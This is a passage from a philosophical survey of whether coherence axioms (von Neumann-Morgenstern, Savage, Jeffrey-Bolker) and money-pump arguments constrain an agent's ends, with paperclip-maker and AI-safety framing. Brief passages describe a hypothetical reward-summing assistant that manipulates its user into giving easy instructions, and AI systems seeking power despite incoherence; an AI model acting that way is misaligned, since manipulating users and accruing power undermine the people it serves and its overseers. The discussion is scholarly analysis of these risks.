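Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks little follows from this. Coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without ruling any out, and an agent whose behaviour is consistent with coherence may still be incoherent.

She imagines a digital assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An outsider could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or that it likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these aims differently in each decision, it is wasting money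 by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace also compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily talking. In the other, one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the people in the second will probably settle their argument and drive off.

As in Dreier's reply about Maurice, the agent's actual preferences are what matter. If the assistant's preferences violate the axioms, it may try to repair them, its makers may do so, or more coherent competitors may replace it. Training could have a similar effect. If developers reward a system for where it ends up and penalize it for each trip, it will score badly when it travels in circles, and training will tend to remove the habit.

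Grace expects repaired preferences to stay close to the original ones. A creature that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue balls and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start preferring one particular sequence of trades, or to develop an unrelated desire. Since it no longer wastes balls on inconsistent trades, it will pursue its ends more effectively and so look more goal-directed.

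Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should always want, by its own standards, to become coherent, and she grants that the argument may not apply to something without preferences, such as a robot that only twitches. Shah's main point still holds, because Grace starts with a creature that already cares about gym memberships or coloured balls. If her account is right, the pressure mostly preserves the ends a creature began with, so an erratic paperclip maker would become a consistent one.

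### Coherence and prediction

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further than Shah in doubting that coherence is a good guide to advanced AI. They argue that rational agents need not satisfy all the axioms, and that maximizing expected utility is often too hard to compute. Even without these problems, they think coherence alone would be uninformative, because an "agent" that does nothing still maximizes some utility function. To predict what an AI will do, we usually need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions it might have.

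One of their own examples shows how much such an assumption can add. Suppose an assistant earns reward for carrying out whatever instruction it currently has, and its utility is the total reward over its whole history:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

where s is the state and c the instruction at each step. If some instructions are easier to satisfy than others, the assistant has a reason to manipulate its user into giving the easy ones. This prediction comes from the form of the utility function, which adds up rewards across instructions. The axioms would equally allow an assistant that gets utility only for leaving its user's choice of instructions alone.

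Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying how developers train AI systems, which systems are likely to succeed in the market, and what the systems can feasibly compute. Levine likewise considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If a robot twitches twenty times and sees a red or green lamp after each twitch, there are about a trillion histories.

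Limits on memory also rule out most of the policies that Shah's construction covers. Suppose a robot twitches a hundred times, sees a lamp's colour before every twitch but the first, and chooses each twitch in a way that depends arbitrarily on all the colours so far. Storing its policy would require a table with more than 10³⁰ entries. So real agents must follow policies with some pattern. But twitching left forever is a very simple pattern, so these limits do not imply that an agent pursues anything.

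An agent can be dangerous without being coherent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers advanced AI systems that violate the axioms or rely on rules of thumb, and argues that they could still respond to the usefulness of power. An AI might seek power even when it has a more direct way to reach its goal, because it may be able to do many things at once and power would still improve its chances. If this is right, arguments about whether an AI will be coherent can't settle whether it will seek power.

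### What this means for neutrality about ends

Shah's construction supports the view that the axioms allow any end. The relabelling proof applies to histories as it does to other outcomes, so an agent could coherently want above all to twitch in a certain sequence, or to travel round San Francisco Bay for as long as it exists. Though neutral about ends, the axioms still have content. They forbid preferring A to B while preferring an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C, whichever histories the letters stand for.

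The same freedom makes it harder to infer conduct from coherence. We can predict that a coherent agent won't pay to travel in circles only if we assume something about its ends, and some assumptions are more neutral than others. If utility depends only on the present state, no agent can want someone to read a certain book or make a paperclip every year. This restricts how ends can extend over time, without favouring books over paperclips. Afriat's assumption is less neutral because it does not fit a monk who wants only a bowl of rice a day, although his preferences may satisfy every axiom.

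## Savage's constant acts and state-independent utility

Savage's theorem may assume something about what agents want, though less explicitly than Afriat's theorem does about shoppers. It derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, which requires stronger axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Two of the axioms require the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state of the world. Savage's proof also relies on an assumption he never listed, which requires the agent to rank acts that could not exist.

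### From bets to beliefs

Savage had seven axioms, which he called postulates. The first is that the agent's preferences between acts are complete and transitive. The three that matter most here require some definitions. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the cook's sixth egg is rotten. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only when the event happens, as she would be if she were sure it wouldn't happen. A constant act has the same consequence in every state. To prefer consequence x to consequence y is to prefer the constant act that yields x to the constant act that yields y.

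- P2 is the sure-thing principle, which Allais's choices violate: consequences that two acts share in some states make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
- P3: if the agent prefers x to y, and an event E is not null, she prefers an act that yields x when E happens to one that yields y when E happens and is otherwise the same.
- P4: suppose the agent prefers x to y and x′ to y′. If she would rather bet on E than on F when winning brings x and losing brings y, she would also rather bet on E than on F when winning brings x′ and losing brings y′.

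Savage inferred the cook's beliefs from whether she would rather bet on the egg or on a coin. P4 makes this possible by requiring her to choose the same way whether the prize is $10, $1,000 or a bicycle. We can put a number on her belief by comparing the egg with a fair lottery of 100 tickets. If she would rather bet on the egg than on any 90 tickets, but prefers any 91 tickets to the egg, her probability that the egg is good lies between 0.90 and 0.91. More tickets narrow the range, and another postulate, P6, ensures there are events fine enough to serve as tickets.

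Once he had the probabilities, Savage found utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, by comparing a constant act with bets between a better consequence and a worse one.

### Umbrellas and picnics

The relabelling proof still works for Savage's theory if we swap consequences in the same way in every state, because no postulate mentions what the consequences are. So any consequence can be the agent's favourite. But the proof can fail if we swap them only in some states. Suppose a man prefers carrying an umbrella to not carrying one, rain or shine. If we exchange "umbrella" and "no umbrella" on sunny days only, he prefers to have an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun. These preferences still satisfy the first two postulates, which depend only on how acts compare and where they agree, but they violate P3. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*,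 use this ordinary preference to show that people need not satisfy P3.

Savage would have replied that having an umbrella is not a consequence in his sense. He discussed a similar case, in which a woman going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but doesn't know whether the picnic will be near water or near a tennis court. Because the better purchase depends on the place, Savage took the consequences to be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racquet while her friends swim. The woman can prefer the swim wherever she is, so her preferences can satisfy P3.

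But the proof requires a constant act for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that one of these acts would give the woman a refreshing swim even in the state where she is sitting on the beach with a racquet. The omelet example has the same problem, because one of its consequences is a good six-egg omelet, and some act must produce it even from five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook may be able to imagine such an act, but Savage's theory also requires her to rank it against breaking the egg into a saucer.

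We could try replacing each consequence with a sum of money the agent finds equally good, since an agent can receive money in any state. Gaifman and Liu object that it is unclear what it would mean for $20 to be as good as a six-egg omelet in a kitchen with only five good eggs. They add that the theory was attractive because it could handle consequences other than money. Even money doesn't suit every case. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) argues that it makes no sense to assume the same consequences are available in every state when the agent might die.

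### The rectangular field

Broome's *Weighing Goods* uses the name "rectangular field assumption" for the requirement that an agent have preferences among all the acts we can form by assigning any consequence to any state. If there are two states, we can picture each act as a point in a rectangle, with its consequence in one state on the horizontal axis and its consequence in the other on the vertical axis. The assumption requires the agent to rank every point in the rectangle.

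Broome defended the axioms by describing outcomes finely, but such descriptions make Savage's requirement for constant acts hard to satisfy. For the mother with one treat, one outcome was "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss". A constant act would have to produce this outcome however the coin lands, but if her daughter gets the treat either way, the toss isn't fair.

*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper 2016) shows how common such acts are. Suppose someone can own a firm or not, and either choice may bring $100 or nothing. If a state specifies what each choice would bring, there are four states, and 16 ways to assign $100 or nothing to them. Only four of these assignments describe possible acts, and neither constant act is among them. "$100 in every state" is impossible because in one state neither choice brings $100, and "nothing in every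 state" is impossible because in another state both do. The economist Robert Aumann had made a similar complaint in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), giving the example of an act that yields "sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise".

The assumption is demanding, but it doesn't restrict ends. A cook who has no view about impossible omelets can still want whatever she likes from the possible ones. She just lacks some of the preferences that Savage uses to measure her utilities.

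### Mr Smith and his wife

Aumann's letter also describes a Mr Smith, whose wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith can bet on the result, but money might have a different value to him if she dies, so his bets may not reveal what he thinks of her chances. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out four versions of the case, and in all of them x dollars are worth x to Mr Smith if his wife lives.

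In one version, he would become more cautious if she died, so x dollars would be worth √x to him then, but x if she survived. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet that the operation will fail, or that it will succeed and a particular ball will be drawn from an urn of five, which has a probability of 1/10. For a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth ½ × 10 = 5 and the bet on success and the ball is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second bet. For a prize of $9, the first bet is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the second is worth 1/10 × 9 = 0.9, so his preference reverses, which violates P4. We can't tell from his bets which event he thinks is more likely, although his beliefs are definite.

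In another version, the man would turn to prayer if his wife died, and x dollars would then be worth −x to him. He thinks the operation has a 2/3 chance of success. He prefers $1 to nothing overall, since 2/3 − 1/3 is positive, but he prefers nothing to $1 if the operation fails, which violates P3. He would also rather have a bet he cannot win than a bet on failure, so Savage's method would imply that he thinks an impossible event is more likely than his wife's death.

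Neither man is reasoning badly. Baccelli concludes that P3 and P4 are conditions for measuring beliefs with bets, not requirements of rationality. If the consequences are sums of money, these postulates do restrict ends. P3, for example, forbids a man from preferring more money if his wife lives and less if she dies.

In his reply to Aumann, Savage removed the restriction by including the wife's fate in the consequences, such as "$50 and she is alive". He accepted that he would then have to consider acts in which she dies medically and yet returns to her husband in good health. Baccelli objects that these acts are impossible and that P3 and P4 no longer exclude anything. The second objection is Broome's worry about emptiness. But P3 and P4 need to exclude something only if they are requirements of rationality, and the two versions of Mr Smith are good evidence that they are not.

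### How probability and utility trade off

The other two versions of Mr Smith satisfy every postulate, but Savage's method still gets his beliefs wrong. Both think his wife has an even chance of surviving the operation. In one version, he would be downhearted without her, and x dollars would then be worth only ½x to him. A bet on success is therefore worth twice as much to him as a bet on failure for the same prize, so the method implies that he gives the operation a 2/3 chance of success. In the other, he would be so devastated without her that no sum of money would matter to him, so the method implies that he is certain she will live.

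The general reason is simple algebra. Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many states, each with a probability above zero. Savage's theorem represents the value of an act f as

EU(f) = p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₙ)u(f(sₙ)).

Now pick any other probabilities q that are above zero in every state, and let utility depend on the state as follows:

v(x, s) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x).

In each state, q(s) × v(f(s), s) equals p(s) × u(f(s)), so every act keeps its expected utility and the agent's preferences stay the same. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, notes that we could even give all of Savage's agents the same beliefs by treating every state as equally likely and adjusting their utilities to fit.

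In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrate this with exchange rates. A dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent has utility proportional to the size of the prize and is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar if a different one of these rates occurs.

| Yen to the dollar | Prize in dollars | Prize in yen | Probability if a dollar has the same utility in every state | Probability if a yen has the same utility in every state |
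|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

If a dollar is equally valuable at every rate, the agent must think the rates equally likely. If a yen is equally valuable at every rate, the agent's indifference requires 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃, which gives the last column. Each assumption makes utility independent of the state and yields a unique set of probabilities, but the two sets differ, and the agent's choices fit both equally well. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni's conclusion that the uniqueness in such theorems is "predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent".

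The same choices can therefore fit different combinations of beliefs and ends. One paperclip maker might give rain a probability of 1/2 and value all paperclips equally. Another might give rain a probability of 1/3 and value a paperclip twice as much if it rains. A bet that pays one paperclip if it rains is worth 1/2 to the first agent and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 to the second. A bet that pays one paperclip if it stays dry is also worth 1/2 to the first and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 to the second. The second agent's expected utilities are always 4/3 of the first's, so they make the same choices.

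This ambiguity is limited because, as Baccelli observes in the 2021 paper, the algebra multiplies utilities only by positive numbers. It therefore preserves the ranking of consequences in every non-null state, and also the ranking of differences in utility. Changing q cannot turn a paperclip maker into someone who hates paperclips. We can tell from the agent's choices whether it wants more paperclips, but not how much they matter to it in the rain compared with dry weather.

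An agent can have an end that makes no difference to his choices if the end concerns which state obtains. Suppose Mr Smith's utility is the money he wins, plus a million if his wife survives an operation. None of his bets affects her survival, so the million adds the same amount to the expected utility of each. He therefore bets exactly like a man with the same beliefs who doesn't care whether she lives. His love for her is compatible with Savage's postulates, but it doesn't affect his ranking of acts unless we allow acts that result in her being alive in states where the operation killed her.

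### Repairing the theory

Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, prove that Savage needed only two constant acts, one better than the other. If the better prize has a utility of 1 and the worse a utility of 0, bets between them are enough to determine the agent's probabilities. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, we then need only an act that produces one in some possible state, so no act has to produce an omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8, and consider an act that yields the omelet if the egg is good and the worse prize if it is rotten. If the cook is indifferent between this act and a bet that yields the better prize with probability 0.6 and the worse prize otherwise, the omelet has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

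The proof covers acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Gaifman and Liu think is enough for real decisions. But it still assumes that the two fixed prizes are worth as much in one state as in another, so it can't determine what Mr Smith believes. If the prizes are $100 and nothing, and he would value the money less if his wife died, he will seem more confident that she will survive than he is.

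Karni and Schmeidler weaken P4 instead. They divide the states into finitely many groups, such as those in which Mrs Smith lives and those in which she dies, and require P4 to hold only for events within the same group. They prove that an agent who satisfies this and the other postulates, and has some strict preference within each group, still maximizes expected utility, with a separate utility function for each group. The cautious Mr Smith therefore counts as maximizing expected utility although he violates P4. However, the agent's preferences no longer determine a unique probability for each group. This is strong evidence that the full version of P4 serves to measure beliefs and is not part of coherence.

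An earlier theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which Baccelli explains in the 2015 paper, recovers the beliefs by adding preferences between hypothetical lotteries. We ask Mr Smith to suppose that his wife has an even chance of surviving, whatever he really thinks, and to compare $50 if she lives with $100 if she dies. If he would be so downhearted without her that money would be worth half as much to him, he is indifferent. A man who valued money equally in both cases would prefer the $100. When the same bets are real, the downhearted man is again indifferent if he believes that her chance is even. The other man is indifferent if he believes that it is 2/3, since 2/3 × 50 = 1/3 × 100. The two men's answers to the hypothetical question differ even though their real bets match.

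Mr Smith can't act on a belief he doesn't have, so these preferences extend to options he could never choose. Baccelli accepts this drawback and thinks any complete solution must have it.

Jacques Drèze, another economist, looked instead at agents who can influence which state occurs. If Mr Smith could pay for a better surgeon, his decision would depend on how much he wanted his wife to live. But in an example of Drèze's, an archer who will win $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is a poor guide to how good he thinks his aim is. Many decision theorists concluded that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent has influence over the state. Baccelli disputed this in a 2019 paper, arguing that, on certain assumptions, the problem is less severe for agents who do not maximize expected utility.

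### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, has no constant acts. States, acts and consequences are all propositions, and the agent ranks only propositions that she considers possible. The central axiom is averaging: if she prefers A to B, and they cannot both be true, then "A or B" must rank between them. For example, if she would rather go to Cardiff than to Bangkok, learning that she is going to one or the other should be better than learning that it is Bangkok and worse than learning that it is Cardiff.

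Mr Smith can now prefer the proposition that his wife lives to the proposition that she dies, without having to rank an act that makes her live in a state where she dies. The theory can therefore include ends that did not affect his bets at all.

The cost is that preferences determine neither probabilities nor desirabilities uniquely. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, and choose any number c for which 1 + c × Des(A) is positive for every proposition A. The following functions then represent the same preferences:

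P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × Des(A)]

Des′(A) = Des(A) / [1 + c × Des(A)]

Suppose Mr Smith's desirabilities all lie between −1 and 1, with his wife's survival at 1 and her death at −1, and he thinks the two equally likely. If c is 1/2, her survival has a new probability of 3/4 and a new desirability of 2/3, while her death has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2. Both readings rank all propositions in the same way, although on the first he fears that she may well die, and on the second he is more hopeful but would find her death worse.

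This leaves more open than the algebra for Savage's theory did. On the original reading, her survival is as far above 0 as her death is below it, but on the new reading her death is three times as far from 0 as her survival. So Mr Smith's preferences determine what he would rather have happen, but not how strong his hopes are compared with his fears. This doesn't rule out any end for him. Other evidence about him, or a principle of charity, could support one reading over the other.

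Uniqueness returns if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound. Any c above zero would make 1 + c × Des(A) negative for some very bad proposition, and any c below zero would make it negative for some very good one, so c must be 0. Savage's postulates require an agent's utilities to be bounded.

### Why utility has to be bounded

Baccelli notes in a footnote to a 2015 paper that Savage's postulates make utility bounded, meaning that the utilities of all consequences lie between two fixed numbers. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips, with no limit on that number, must therefore violate one of the postulates.

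Only P6 fails. Suppose an agent prefers act f to act g, and take any consequence x. P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events so that the agent still prefers f to g if we change either act's consequence to x throughout any one event.

Let f be the St Petersburg gamble with prizes in paperclips: 2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number of paperclips is infinite. Let g be the same gamble except that it gives nothing for heads on the first toss. The agent prefers f to g because f gives more paperclips if the first toss lands heads and the same number otherwise.

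Since f's expected number of paperclips is infinite, any division of the states into finitely many events has at least one event that contributes an infinite amount to it. If we change f to yield no paperclips in that event, f loses an infinite expected number of paperclips, while its advantage over g was only one. The agent now prefers g, so no finite division satisfies P6.

This restricts an agent's preferences and not just what we can measure, but an agent can still always want more paperclips. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is n/(n + 1,000), which rises with n but never reaches 1. Three thousand paperclips have a utility of 0.75, so this agent would rather have 3,000 for certain than a 3/4 chance of any number, however large, and a 1/4 chance of none. An agent with linear utility would take the gamble if it offered more than 4,000.

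The limit applies equally to lives and paperclips, but it restricts agents more when their ends have no natural maximum. Someone who wants only her daughter's recovery can satisfy the postulate without trying, while someone who wants to save as many lives as possible must give up valuing each life equally, however many are at stake, when she takes risks. Like continuity, P6 therefore constrains how an agent may pursue an end that has no maximum.

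The conflict arises only because Savage allowed acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If every act has finitely many, as in Gaifman and Liu's version, no act has an infinite expected number of paperclips, and an agent with linear utility can satisfy the first six postulates. Savage was reluctant to exclude infinite acts. He granted that lifespans rounded to the nearest second come in finitely many lengths, but thought the same reasoning would rule out infinite sets in all applied mathematics, where they are very useful. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory is meant as a philosophical foundation for probability, so mathematical convenience is not enough to justify the assumption. Their reply seems right if the question is what an agent may want. A paperclip maker that never faces a gamble with infinitely many prizes has no occasion to violate P6, and it would be odd to call its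 end incoherent because of a gamble nobody can offer.

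## Whether money-pump arguments presuppose ends

The axioms could be neutral about ends even if the reasons for obeying them depended on particular ends. The best-known reason is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. If the argument works only on agents that want money, it gives other agents no reason to avoid cyclic preferences.

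### Three trades with a dean

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the better title matters more to him than a little money. For the same reason, he prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract.

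| Trade | He gives up | He receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | $20 |
| Second | C | B | $40 |
| Third | B | A | $60 |

The academic again has the contract he started with, is $60 poorer, and would pay to go round again. The argument assumes that:

- his last contract is the same outcome as his first, apart from the fees
- he would rather keep the money than lose it
- he acts on each preference separately, whatever he has already traded or paid
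- he does not foresee the later offers.

### A fee in any currency

An agent that doesn't care about money loses nothing it values by paying the dean. Gustafsson therefore lets the fee be any change that the agent dislikes. He calls one prospect a "souring" of another if it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same.

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible but also prefers red ones to blue, blue to green and green to red. A trader could get it to swap 1,000 red paperclips for 999 green ones, those for 998 blue ones, and those for 997 red ones. An agent that wanted to save lives but had a similar cycle of preferences about which of three hospitals saved them would lose lives in the same way.

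The fee must be small enough for the agent to accept. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, and so also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. This excludes an agent that cares about colour only to break ties between equal numbers of paperclips. That agent would swap red for green, green for blue and blue for red, but it would never give up a paperclip to do so. If there is nothing else to charge it, nobody can exploit its cyclic preferences. So the argument works only if the agent has some further end, whatever it is, that it will trade off against the preferences in the cycle.

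The case is different if an agent enjoys trading, because the enjoyment is then part of the outcome, and a fee that only pays for it is not a souring. Arnold, who kept paying to move around a spa, got a pleasant afternoon for his money. Suppose the academic enjoyed haggling. If each trade were worth $5 to him as entertainment, three trades would still leave him $45 worse off, but if each were worth $20, he would be no worse off.

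### Resources as a measuring stick

To choose a fee in Gustafsson's way, we must already know of something the agent dislikes. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has described how coherence arguments can do without this knowledge by assuming that there is some resource, such as money or energy, that the agent generally wants more of, if only to spend on other things. We can then use the resource to measure what else the agent wants. The agent prefers X to Y if it spends the resource to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same state by spending less of it, whatever the world was like, it has wasted some of the resource.

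This version assumes something about the agent's ends, because the observer picks the resource in advance. The assumption is mild for money, which both a paperclip maker and a lifesaver can use. But an agent whose end was to use up energy would look wasteful by this measure while doing what it wanted. The measure also misleads if the agent cares how it spends the resource. Someone who pays more at a local shop because she wants the shop to survive is not wasting the difference.

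### Adding up the trades

Another objection is that the value of a package need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who would pay $20 for each of three trades by itself need not be willing to pay $60 for all three, and so may not accept the total loss. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) discusses a version of this objection that the philosopher Frederic Schick made prominent in 1986. Schwarz describes the same objection to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. An agent that cares about the net result of its transactions has no obvious reason to accept all the bets together just because it would accept each one by itself.

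The academic could therefore see where the trades are leading and refuse the last one. He would then have B and be out $40, when he could have had A and been out $60. If he prefers to stop there, his preference between the two contracts must depend on what he has already traded or paid. If he does not prefer to stop, he is acting against his preference.

Some of this dependence is harmless, since $20 may matter more to him once he has paid $40. Gustafsson avoids the problem by charging only once. In his version, the academic swaps A for C and C for B without paying, then pays to swap B for A. The fee only has to be small enough that the academic would rather have A and pay it than keep B.

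### An academic who sees it coming

Rationality does not require an agent to know what a trader is hiding, so Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in money-pump arguments as someone who knows no more than the agent does. But the standard pump fails if the agent knows all the offers in advance. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that the agent in the pump acts as if each choice were his last.

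Suppose the dean announces all three offers and charges only for the last. The academic can work backwards. He knows he would pay to swap B for A, so swapping C for B would leave him with A minus the fee, which he likes less than C. He therefore swaps A for C, refuses the next offer and pays nothing.

Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this pump, and offers another that works on people who use it. The academic again starts with A, and the dean announces these offers:

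1. Pay $20 and keep A, with no further offers.
2. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, with no further offers.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap A for C or keep A.

If he reached the last offer, he would take C, which he prefers to A. Refusing B would therefore get him C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. This means that refusing the first offer would get him B, and he would rather have A and be $20 poorer. So he accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a contract he could have kept by refusing every offer, although nobody has hidden anything from him.

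This argument still assumes that his ends last from the first offer to the final one. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss an example by the philosopher David Christensen that shows why this assumption matters. A man thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent, and his wife thinks it is 50 per cent. A bookie offers the husband a bet that pays him $1 if it stays dry and costs him $3 if it rains, and offers the wife a bet that pays her $2 if it rains and costs her $2 if it stays dry. Both accept. Each bet is fair given that person's own estimate, and neither spouse is irrational, but together they lose $1 whatever the weather.

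Easwaran and Stern conclude that a guaranteed loss counts against a group only to the extent that its members share something they value and can coordinate. They apply the same test to one person at different times. The academic passes it if he cares about the same bank balance throughout. Isaac Levi went further and held that arguments involving choices at different times are never valid, a view that Rabinowicz questions in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006).

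### Sticking to a plan

The academic might resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson examines several accounts of how this could work. The academic might keep his resolution even though he prefers C when the last offer comes, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference. Or the academic might change his preferences when he makes the plan, but then he has given up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do.

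A more promising idea is that he cares about keeping to his plans, or about not being a money pump, for its own sake. He could then prefer "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having abandoned it", and refuse every offer without acting against any preference.

Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. When the last offer comes, the earlier opportunities are sunk costs, and having once made a plan does not in itself give the academic a reason to carry it out. Gustafsson acknowledges that this is a "substantial restriction on what can be rationally preferred" and a departure from purely formal decision theory. He also counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, which is close to Broome's principle.

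Here the argument against cycles does rule out particular ends. These ends are common, since many people take pride in keeping their resolutions and hate to be exploited. But someone who wants to stay neutral about ends can limit the argument to agents who happen not to care about keeping resolutions or being exploited. The dean can still exploit an academic who cares only about his title and his money. If an academic does care about his plans, his outcomes are described in finer detail, and his preferences among them may contain no cycle, as with Maurice's holidays.

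### Paying to avoid an offer

Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She has a ticket that gives her a 2/3 chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is 1/3. If she reaches the toss, a trader will offer her a sure $1 million instead. She knows she would accept, leaving her with a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers her original 1/3 chance of $3 million, so she pays a small fee now to prevent the offer, although she could have declined it for free.

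Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that such losses need not trouble an agent with absolute duties. In one of his examples, Ronnie has a duty not to kill, but may take a 1 per cent risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie should pull the trigger if he doesn't know which chamber is next. He should not pull it if he knows that the chamber is loaded, because of his duty, or if he knows that it is empty, because he would frighten Amber for nothing.

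So Ronnie would pay someone not to tell him which chamber is next. If only the deaths and the fright matter, he is wasting his money, since he could listen and then pull the trigger anyway. But he might then knowingly kill Amber, which he refuses to do. Barrington replies that a pump shows only that an agent ends up with a worse outcome, and Ronnie doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone. We could instead count broken duties as part of the outcomes. Ronnie is then paying for something he cares about, and he is no more exploited than Arnold in the spa.

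Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. An agent that puts lives before paperclips would give up a thousand paperclips to raise, however slightly, the chance of saving a life. A trader could therefore take the paperclips with almost no risk of having to provide anything in return. Gustafsson grants that the principle against such trades may be less plausible than the one against sure losses, but he still finds it compelling and thinks it fanatical to accept any sacrifice for a minute improvement in one's chances.

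But in return for its thousand paperclips, this agent gets a slightly better chance of saving a life. We can call the trade bad only if we think that improvement is not worth the paperclips, and the agent thinks it is. So this argument depends on a view about how to weigh one end against another. The argument against cycles does not, because the academic gets nothing for his fee.

### Incomplete preferences

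Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorem exists. Dominated strategies do not appear in the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, or of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

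Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap, but they rely on assumptions that could be false, so they are not theorems. Thornley thinks the money-pump arguments for completeness fail. Suppose an agent has no view on whether a Fabergé egg (A) is better than its long-lost wedding album (B). It still has no view if the egg comes with a one-dollar charge (A⁻), although it prefers A to A⁻. It might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, and so pay a dollar for an egg it already had.

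The agent need not make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it may keep B but may not take A⁻.

Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its choices. Suppose the agent turns down A, knowing that it will then have to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to choose C. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A knowing that both remaining options were worse.

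Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for completeness, which is meant to force the agent to pay. The agent starts with the egg and knows that it will get these offers, each of which it receives only if it has refused the ones before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1, or keep the egg for nothing.

The agent has no preference between the two options at the end, so it might pay for the album. Refusing the free album therefore risks ending up paying for it, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the free album. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would avoid that risk and take the free album. If so, the agent is in effect choosing between the egg for $2 and the free album at the second offer, and might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks paying $2 for the egg, and can't lead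 to anything the agent prefers to paying $1, which is why it pays the $1.

Thornley's rule blocks this reasoning. An agent that has refused the free album will not pay for it later, and one that has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not pay $2 for it. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the free egg or the free album. The free egg is better than the egg for $1, and the free album is not worse, so Gustafsson's own kind of caution now favours refusing.

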